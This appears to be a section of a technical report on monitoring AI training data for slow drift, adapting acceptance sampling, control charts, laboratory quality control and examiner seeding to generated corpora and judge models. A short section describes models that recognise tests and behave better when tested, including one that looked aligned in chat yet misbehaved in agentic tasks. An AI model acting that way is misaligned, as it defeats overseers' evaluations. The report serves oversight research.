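Data teams already use small models to choose between pretraining corpora. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that the choice can depend on an arbitrarily set learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. At one rate, a 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on a standard web corpus than on a more strictly deduplicated version, but a slightly higher rate reversed the order.

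A much lower learning rate made the comparison more reliable. The small model's ranking of 23 versions of a corpus then had a correlation above 0.95 with that of a tuned 1-billion-parameter model. The formula for Δf helps explain why, since the first-order sum determines the result when steps are small, while larger steps add terms that depend on the model and its settings. The study measured prediction error, not attitudes. With very small steps, a model's attitudes may move too little to change its answers, so an overseer would probably have to compare the probabilities of opposing answers.

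Ye and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to find datasets that had side effects on behaviour, then trained five other models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on them. For 72 percent of the datasets, the side effect appeared in all five models. The figure was 84 percent when judge models had correctly predicted the effect from the data, but 53 percent when none had. A small model is therefore least reliable for effects that are hard to predict from the data, which is where an overseer needs it most. The study included only effects that the small model showed, so it did not measure how often a small model would miss an effect that appears in a large one.

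A partly trained copy of the main model may be a better stand-in than a small model from another family, since subliminal learning often depends on a shared starting point. The overseer should mix the new batch with the usual training data, because some effects disappear when a model trains on the suspicious examples alone.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass even if its ordinary behaviour has changed. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7, on average, for how likely they were to come from a test. However, the questions that looked most like tests did not show less drift than the others.

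Comparing two models removes the problem only if both recognise tests equally often, and training data can change how often a model does so. After medical training, 11 to 15 percent of questions led Qwen to mention in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 34 percent after training on risky financial advice. Small models have an advantage because the ability to recognise tests grows with model size, according to evidence Kaplan cites. An overseer can also take questions from real conversations, or include tasks in which the model takes actions instead of answering questions. In an experiment Kaplan cites, safety training made a model's chat answers look aligned, but the model continued to misbehave in such tasks.

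### A dose-response experiment for slow drift

No experiment has tested whether these methods can detect slow drift made of acceptable examples. A suitable experiment would start with pairs of answers to the same questions, with one answer supporting each side of a political issue. Reviewers who do not know the experiment's purpose would check each answer separately, and the experimenters would keep only pairs in which both answers pass. They would then build training sets of equal size in which one side supplies 50, 52, 54, 56, 58 or 60 percent of the answers. A corpus that starts evenly split and drifts by one percentage point per batch would have these mixtures after 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 batches. Each set should keep the replacements made in the previous one, as Kaplan's did.

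The experiment needs several controls:

- Models trained on separate random draws from the 50 percent mixture would measure the noise from both data and training.
- A set with answers from one side only would confirm that the test can detect a large shift.
- Sets that change the writing style by equal amounts, but not the opinions, would reveal whether an activation reading responds to opinion or to any change.

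The experimenters should fit a line to the results of all the runs, because this uses the data more efficiently than comparing two mixtures at a time. The standard error of the slope is s/√Σ(x − x̄)², where s is the standard deviation of the results around the line and x is the percentage from the favoured side in each run. With s = 4 and two runs per mixture, or 12 runs in total, they could detect a slope of about one point in the model for each point in the data. Detecting a slope of half a point would take eight runs per mixture.

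Testing larger doses of 70, 80 and 90 percent would show whether the effect is proportional to the dose. If it is, a data team could easily measure the effect of a large dose and use it to calculate the effect of a small one. That calculation would be badly wrong if the model's answers stay the same as the dose rises and then change suddenly, as Qwen's did with reasoning on. The experiment should also train another set of models on the mixtures in sequence, since drift reaches a real series of models in that order. Repeating the experiment at three model sizes would test whether results from the smallest model predict those from the largest.

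The experimenters should also run the document tests on the same mixtures. With an error-free judge, counting opinions in about 9,800 documents from each batch can detect a rise from 50 to 52 percent. Detecting the same rise by training models would take about 63 runs on each side, if s is 4 and the models shift as much as the data. Counting takes far less work when someone knows what to count, so the experiment should include a second trait that readers cannot see in the text, such as one spread by selecting among ordinary preference pairs. Training a model would be worth the extra work if it revealed that trait at doses where the document tests found nothing.

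## Inspecting batches, checking the reviewers and finding the cause

Factories, hospital laboratories and examination boards handle long streams of items that look acceptable individually. They have methods for judging a whole delivery from a sample, noticing when a reviewer's standards have changed, and responding to an alarm.

### Acceptance sampling

In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws a random sample from a delivery, called a lot, to decide whether to accept or reject the whole lot. The sample is not meant to estimate the lot's quality. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a guide from the US standards institute, the US military first applied the method to bullets in the Second World War, because testing a bullet destroys it.

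NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan written as (52, 3). The inspector draws 52 items and accepts the lot if at most three are defective. If a share p of a large lot is defective, the probability of acceptance is

P = Σ C(52, d) pᵈ (1 − p)⁵²⁻ᵈ, summed from d = 0 to d = 3,

where C(52, d) is the number of ways to choose d items from 52. The plan's *operating curve* plots P against p:

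| Share of the lot that is defective | Probability that the plan accepts the lot |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 98.0% |
| 3% | 93.0% |
| 5% | 73.9% |
| 7% | 50.2% |
| 10% | 22.3% |
| 12% | 11.5% |

Suppose the inspector checks every item in each rejected lot and replaces the defective ones. The average share of items that are still defective after inspection is then about P × p, which never exceeds 3.7 percent, however bad the supplier's lots are. For lots of 10,000 items, 3 percent of them defective, the inspector checks an average of 753 items per lot.

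The formula depends on only one property of the lot, its share of defects, p. If sound documents about software replace every document on a rare subject, p stays at zero and the plan is certain to accept the lot, however large the sample.

A data team can adapt the plan by counting some acceptable kind of content instead of defects. The (52, 3) plan is much too small for this, since it accepts 98 percent of batches when that kind makes up 2 percent of them and 93 percent when it makes up 3 percent. To accept 95 percent of batches at the 2 percent level and only 10 percent at the 3 percent level, the team needs to draw about 2,000 examples and allow up to 50 of that kind. To protect rare content, the team would set a minimum instead of a maximum. The limit is fixed, so it doesn't drift with the data, but someone has to choose in advance which kind of content to count. Each decision also ignores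 all earlier batches, which is why NIST calls sampling plans "one-shot deals" and treats long-run quality control as a separate task.

### Rational subgroups

Long-run control depends on how the team groups examples to form each point on a chart. SAS's *Characteristics of Shewhart Charts* recounts Walter Shewhart's 1931 advice to choose groups that vary as little as possible within themselves and as much as possible from one another. *The Forgotten Art of Rational Subgrouping*, a textbook chapter, describes a *rational subgroup* as items produced under similar conditions and close together in time. Differences within such a group reflect ordinary variation, so an unusually large difference between groups suggests a specific cause.

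Groups that are too broad hide changes. In the chapter's example, a monthly chart of infections with the bacterium *C. difficile* shows one extreme value and a lasting improvement, but plotting the same counts every two months hides both. A monthly batch from many suppliers can hide changes in the same way. Suppose one supplier provides 5 percent of a batch, and the share of neutral answers in its examples falls by 20 percentage points. The share in the whole batch falls by only one point, which nobody will notice if it normally varies by that much between batches. On a separate chart for the supplier, where the standard deviation might be three points, the fall would be nearly seven standard deviations.

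Groups can also be too narrow. If someone weighs herself three times each morning and sets alarm limits from the differences between those three readings, ordinary day-to-day changes in her weight will set off alarms. A data team makes the same mistake if it sets limits from the variation among documents within one crawl.

The chapter recommends collecting data at least as finely as the change a team hopes to detect, because the team can't recover missing detail later. For generated training data, this means storing the supplier, the generating model and its version, the prompt and the date with every example.

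### Patient results as a check on the instrument

Medical laboratories check their instruments by testing control materials with known contents at set times. *Clustering of patient-derived laboratory data* explains that these checks work well for random errors and large sudden faults, but a slow bias from ageing reagents or worn parts can stay below their alarm threshold for long periods. Some laboratories therefore also chart patients' results. One high result may just mean the patient is ill, but the average over many patients should stay fairly steady.

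*Application and insights on patient-based real-time quality control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault at a Beijing hospital that this method would have caught. About 30.0 percent of patients normally tested positive for a thyroid antibody, but this rose to 46.1 percent in June 2024 and 61.4 percent in July. Among people having routine health checks, the rate rose from 11.0 percent to 30.0 percent and then 52.5 percent. Tests on control materials did not reveal the fault. The laboratory had also compared the old and new reagents on ten patients' samples at each change of batch, and the results had passed.

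The cause was a faulty reagent batch with tiny clots and large differences between vials. The laboratory replaced the batch, recalled reports and retested patients. The team found the pattern only by looking back, so the detection delay can't be measured from this case. But June's average was already above 38.3 percent, the upper daily limit calculated from nine months of earlier data, so a chart in daily use would probably have raised an alarm that month.

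Ma and colleagues also warn that every new reagent batch can pass a comparison with the previous one while small errors in the same direction add up. *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change* gives a common criterion for patient samples, a difference of less than 10 percent between old and new reagents. If five successive batches each read 4 percent higher than the one before, all five would meet this criterion, but the fifth would read 22 percent too high. A data team that compares each delivery only with the previous one can miss drift in the same way.

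In *Moving average procedures as an additional tool for real-time analytical quality control*, Lukić and Ignjatović (2021) measured detection delays for a small laboratory in Belgrade. They added artificial errors to past results and counted how many more results it took for a moving average to cross its limit.

| Test | Added error | Median number of results before the alarm | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
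| Sodium | +4% | 7 | 10 |
| Sodium | +1% | 25 | 180 |
| Cholesterol | +10% | 65 | 225 |
| Creatinine | −15% | 20 | 44 |
| Creatinine | +15% | 86 | 360 |

Healthy people's sodium levels differ very little, so even a small error stands out. Creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to assess the kidneys, varies much more. The laboratory ran about 100 creatinine tests a day, so it would usually detect a 15 percent rise within a day but could take more than three days.

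Two newer methods remove some of the variation between patients. In *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared each patient's creatinine with that patient's previous result. They scored a rise of more than 19 percent as +1 and a fall of more than 19 percent as −1, and tracked the total over the last 20 patients. The method detected an artificial 15 percent error after a median of 34 patients if it was upward and 29 if it was downward, which took 18 minutes in both cases. It raised false alarms in 8 of 55 stretches of unaltered data from a single week, or roughly one a day. The team set the method's limits using data from the same week, so it could perform worse on new data.

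In *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used three identical instruments in one hospital. From a random time each day, they added about 7 percent of a typical value to one instrument's creatinine results. A chart of all that instrument's patients flagged 6.8 percent of the affected results. This rose to 15.6 percent when they left out departments with unusually high or variable results, such as nephrology, and to 28.8 percent when they also divided the instrument's average by that of a second instrument.

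The last step raised the false-alarm rate from 5.0 to 11.6 percent of unaffected results. The gain from leaving out the unusual departments disappeared when the team used stricter limits. For an error that grew steadily through the day, the median delay was 59 results with all patients, 74 without the unusual departments, and 30 with the second instrument.

A data team can copy both designs. It can give each new version of a generator a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with those from earlier versions, or it can give two generators the same questions and chart the difference between their answers. The second design misses any change that both generators share, for example because both learned from the same new web crawl. Either design would take longer to detect a change than it does in the laboratories, because a faulty instrument shifts every result, while drift in a corpus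 may affect one example in a hundred.

### How examination boards check their markers

Examination boards need to distinguish changes in a marker's judgement from changes in the answers. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) describes how four British boards do this. Senior examiners agree on a definitive mark for selected answers, and the marking software mixes these "seeds" into each marker's work, typically making up about 5 percent of it. Markers don't know which answers are seeds. If a marker's score differs too much from the definitive mark, the board may give guidance, retrain the marker or stop them from marking.

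In 2015, physics markers gave the definitive mark to 94.7 percent of about 2.2 million seeds. They were too severe on 59,683 and too lenient on 56,758, so the errors nearly cancelled out. An overseer looking for drift needs to know the direction of the errors as well as the agreement rate, because if all the errors had been lenient, the agreement rate would have been the same but the average mark would have been higher.

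The acceptable level of agreement depends on the task. NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, expects nearly 100 percent on a simple two-point mathematics question but accepts 60 percent on a complex writing task with a six-point scale.

Seeds test markers against this year's standard. To detect a change between years, an agency has its current markers rescore old papers without relying on the earlier marks, then compares the two sets of marks. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess warn in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that the usual statistical tests assume the wrong sampling model for such data. If the markers have drifted, the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* lists the options as retraining or dismissing them, rescoring the papers they marked, or adjusting the scores for the measured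 drift.

### Anchor items for judge models

A data team can test a judge model with anchor items, an unchanging set of examples that people have already labelled. The judge should score all of them with every batch, because a company that hosts a judge model may update it without notice. The team has to use the same prompt and settings for the anchor items as for the batch.

Comparing verdicts item by item makes this check sensitive. Suppose an old judge labels 400 of 1,000 anchor items as supporting some policy, and its replacement labels 430 of the same items that way. If 50 items changed to "supporting" and 20 changed the other way, the standard deviation of the gap is √70, or about 8.4, so the new judge is very probably more inclined to find support. If the judges had instead labeled two separate random samples, the standard deviation would be about 22, and a gap of 30 could easily be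 chance. When the item-by-item comparison shows such a shift, the team should rescore the fixed reference with the new judge before comparing any batch with that reference.

The anchor verdicts must come from people. Some teams train a new judge on the old one's labels, and the two will then agree even if both are wrong. If each new version changes its verdict on 1 percent of the items, always towards "supporting", every version agrees with its predecessor on 99 percent of items, but after ten updates a tenth of the verdicts have changed. Only a comparison with the original human labels reveals this drift.

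Anchor items also become less useful over time. If they leak into a judge's training data, the judge may give the right verdicts on them from memory while its standards shift on everything else, so the team should keep a second set that it rarely uses. An old set contains no text from new generators, so the team can add newly labelled items each year, as long as it keeps the old items and reports results for old and new separately.

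Some judges give a probability instead of a verdict. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, designed a CUSUM chart that tests whether such probabilities still match what happens. It needs only the stated probabilities and the true outcomes. They describe a mismatch with the formula

g(x) = δxᵞ / [δxᵞ + (1 − x)ᵞ],

where x is the stated probability and g(x) the corrected one. If δ and γ are both 1, no correction is needed. For an image classifier, they estimated δ at 0.89 and γ at 0.17, so when it was 99 percent confident that a picture contained a vehicle, the true probability was about 66 percent. After this correction, the chart adds up the evidence from each new outcome that the probabilities have gone wrong again. Franck and colleagues tested the chart on simulated data and on the image classifier. To use it on a judge model,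 a data team would need people to label a small random sample from every batch.

### From an alarm to a cause

During six months of normal use, the moving averages in Belgrade raised 17 alarms on 73,059 results. Lukić and Ignjatović investigated each alarm in the same order, stopping once they had an explanation. They first looked at the patients whose results had triggered it, then retested three samples from the previous day, then tested the control materials, and finally read the instrument's maintenance log.

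Eleven alarms came from the patients or their samples, such as a patient with a history of extremely high cholesterol. Two alarms came from the instrument, which had begun to misread sodium slightly. In both cases the control materials had shifted by about half a standard deviation but still passed. Four alarms were unexplained. So most alarms were not caused by the fault the chart was meant to find, and a data team should expect the same.

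A data team should first rescore the anchor items and some documents from an earlier batch. If those scores have changed, the judge caused the alarm. The team should then read the examples that contributed most to the alarm, since hundreds of pages from one website can move an average by themselves.

Next, the team draws a fresh random sample from the same batch. Chance has often exaggerated the measure that triggers an alarm, and a new sample removes that bias. It also allows a looser threshold. If a search of 50,000 words flags 50 of them, the second sample has to test only those 50, each at a significance level of one in a thousand instead of one in a million. A fresh sample shows whether the batch differs from the reference, but the team has to wait for the next delivery to learn whether the source has changed permanently.

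The team can then break the batch down by source, generator, prompt and date, as OpenAI did when it traced most mentions of goblins to one personality. It should use one of these at a time, because four generators, 25 prompts and four weeks make 400 combinations, and a sample of 10,000 examples would leave only 25 for each. A jump on one date suggests an update or a new prompt, while a steady climb suggests that some output is returning as input.

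With generated data, the team can also test the suspected cause. If both the generator and the prompt changed in July, it can give the same questions to the old and new generators, trying both prompts with each. If the answers shift only under the new prompt, with either generator, the prompt caused the shift. Web pages can't be tested this way, so the cause of drift in web data is harder to establish.

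### Describing the difference in words

Breaking down a batch shows where a difference comes from, but may not show what the difference is. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe such differences automatically in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They pass each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and use a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activations into 65,536 features, most of which have a short label such as "mentions of dogs". They then calculate the share of documents in each dataset that activate each feature, and rank the features by the difference. A language model relabels and summarises the top 200, and a judge model checks the descriptions against the documents.

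In tests with known differences, such as film descriptions from different genres, the top five features scored an average of 0.75 to 0.8 for matching the right answer, where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related. On real chatbot answers, the method found larger differences than two methods that used only language models and cost two to eight times as much.

Jiang and colleagues examined 10,000 examples from the fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, the open model that learned to deny true claims about inventions. They looked for features of questions that tended to occur with unrelated features of answers. Mathematical questions often occurred with a feature for "hope", because many of the answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A reviewer reading only one of these answers would not object to the phrase. The trained model had picked it up, and even used it on some programming questions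 that had several parts and a named character. A language model asked to find such correlations missed this one.

The method ranks features by the difference in their shares, which favours common features. A kind of document that falls from 0.1 percent to zero changes by only 0.1 points, less than the chance variation of a common feature in samples of 10,000. A team worried about tail loss should divide each difference by its standard error and correct for the number of features. The features also depend on what the autoencoder learned. About 4,000 had no label, possibly because Goodfire, which made the autoencoder, had removed many features concerning harmful content, which an overseer might specifically want.

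In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved method without an autoencoder does about as well as one with an autoencoder. A language model reads two models' answers to the same question and lists the differences. A program groups similar differences from 1,000 questions, and a language model sums up each group in a sentence. Kempf and colleagues tested these descriptions on 500 new questions, measuring *frequency*, the share of questions on which a described behaviour appeared, and *accuracy*, how often the behaviour, when it appeared, was in the predicted model.

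Across three pairs of models, the two methods had similar frequency and accuracy, but the simpler one gave more abstract descriptions. When comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method reported that the newer version used tables, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent. Only the simpler method detected that another model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

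Neither method found that a third model had been trained to assume its users were women, because its answers to these questions rarely showed this assumption. Descriptions of text will miss traits like those in the subliminal learning experiments for the same reason. The study also compared models' answers rather than training corpora, and the simpler method needs paired answers. A data team can produce pairs by giving old and new generators the same questions, but web documents are not naturally paired, so the autoencoder method suits them better. With either method, the team should treat a description as a guess and count how often it holds in documents the program has not seen.

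### Choosing a response

*Quarantine*, holding back a batch or one supplier's part of it, is the easiest response to reverse. If the alarm was false, the team has lost only time. But it does not affect earlier batches that drifted too little to trigger an alarm. And if the supplier is the main source of some rare content, holding back its data causes tail loss.

*Reweighting* changes how often each kind of example is used in training. It reduced Tülu 3's false denials, but it can discard a lot of good material. If one side's share of a batch of 100,000 answers has risen from 40 to 52 percent, restoring 40 percent by deletion means removing 20,000 acceptable answers from that side. The team should choose them at random, because deleting the ones with the lowest quality scores could shift something else. Repeating the other side's answers avoids the loss but adds no new content, and reweighting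 cannot bring back a subject that has disappeared. Balanced data may not be enough to correct a model that already leans to one side, as the experiments with survey answers showed.

*Fresh human data* can restore missing content. At the $20 per document assumed earlier, 1,000 new documents in a dying dialect cost $20,000, while measuring whether a type of document that makes up one in 1,000 has halved would cost $940,000. Buying a guaranteed minimum can therefore make more sense than monitoring when a team already knows what content it wants to keep. Text from before 2022 is even cheaper where it covers the subject.

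*Changing the reward or prompt* removes the cause, so later batches should improve without further work. It acts slowly. For example, GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins. It can also remove something useful. When Anthropic dropped the business-skills training that had made a model dishonest, the next model apparently became less robust against adversarial agents.

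*Filtering* is meant to reject every example of the unwanted kind, but it also removes some legitimate documents, and their share of the removals depends on how common the unwanted kind is. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of unwanted documents and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. If a tenth of a batch of 100,000 is unwanted, the filter removes 9,000 unwanted documents and 4,500 legitimate ones. If only 1 percent is unwanted, it removes 900 unwanted documents and 4,950 legitimate ones, so more than five in six removals are legitimate documents. This share is therefore highest early in a slow drift, when unwanted documents are still rare.

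The losses are also uneven. The detector of machine-written text that Visokay and colleagues used wrongly flagged human-written bilingual pages far more often than English ones. Using it as a filter would delete more than a quarter of the human-written bilingual pages, causing the kind of tail loss the team was trying to prevent. Filtering should therefore usually come last, after the team has read a random sample of what the filter would remove.

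### A monitoring plan for a monthly batch

Suppose a laboratory receives 240,000 generated questions and answers each month, 80,000 from each of three suppliers. It has kept all the examples from its first 24 batches as a fixed reference. Every month, a judge model scores 10,000 examples from each supplier. These include 1,000 on each of four contested policies and 6,000 drawn at random from everything the supplier sent.

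From these scores the team computes eight measures for each supplier:

- the share of answers that support each of the four policies
- the combined share of rare subjects
- the Good-Turing estimate of unseen subjects
- the share of examples in minority dialects
- the average length of an answer

This makes 24 series to chart. The *alarm budget* is the number of false alarms the team has time to investigate, here a little over one a year.

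| Check | Compared with | False alarms expected per month |
|---|---|---|
| 24 CUSUM charts, k = 0.5, h = 5.62 | Fixed reference | 0.028 |
| 24 Shewhart charts with limits at 3.5 standard deviations | Last ten batches | 0.011 |
| Search of all 240,000 examples for any of 50,000 words that has become more than 1.5 times as common | Equal-sized sample of the fixed reference | at most 0.050 |
| Judge model on 1,000 anchor items | Human labels and the judge's earlier verdicts | 0.010 |
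| Ten models trained on recent data and ten on the reference, every six months | Each other | 0.008 |

The total is 0.107, or about one false alarm every nine months. The actual rate will be somewhat higher, because 24 batches give only rough estimates of the normal average and variation. The word search covers every example because a program can do it with little computation. It allows for a rise of up to 50 percent because ordinary changes in wording would otherwise trigger it every month. For a word that used to appear in 1 example per 1,000, the search has about an 80 percent chance of raising an alarm once the rate reaches 2.3 per 1,000.

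The judge's scores are less sensitive. If a supplier's support for a policy normally varies by 2 points from month to month, the CUSUM chart takes about four months to detect a lasting rise of 4 points, and nearly a year to detect one of 2 points. If support climbs by 0.1 points a month, the chart signals after about 22 months, by which time support has risen by 2.2 points.

People label 200 random examples a month to check the judge's error rates. They also read 50 examples whose subject occurs only once, in case the apparent variety is nonsense. At two minutes each, the 250 examples take about eight hours.

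One named person, the data-quality lead, receives every alarm and can hold back a supplier's data. The lead should not be the person who buys the data or has to meet the training deadline. Someone else approves changes to the reference and the log of expected changes, so that nobody can clear an alarm by redefining what is normal. The lead has two working days to run the anchor items and test a fresh sample, and two weeks to look for a cause. If the lead finds none, they record the alarm as unexplained, double that supplier's sample for the next three months and leave the reference unchanged.

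Suppose support for rent control in the second supplier's answers starts at 40 percent and rises by half a percentage point a month. The chart raises an alarm after about nine months, when support is between 44 and 45 percent. The judge's verdicts on the anchor items have not changed, and 1,000 fresh examples confirm the rise. Support in the other two suppliers' answers is steady, so support in the batch as a whole has risen by only 1.5 points.

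Splitting the supplier's examples by date shows a steady climb in support for rent control. The supplier then explains that its prompt includes five sample answers, which it replaces each month with the previous month's highest-scoring ones. The lead asks it to answer 1,000 of the same questions again with the original five, and support returns to about 40 percent. The supplier restores the original five and regenerates its rent-control examples from the past nine months. Filtering out supportive answers would have been quicker, but it would have deleted legitimate opinions and left the feedback loop in place.
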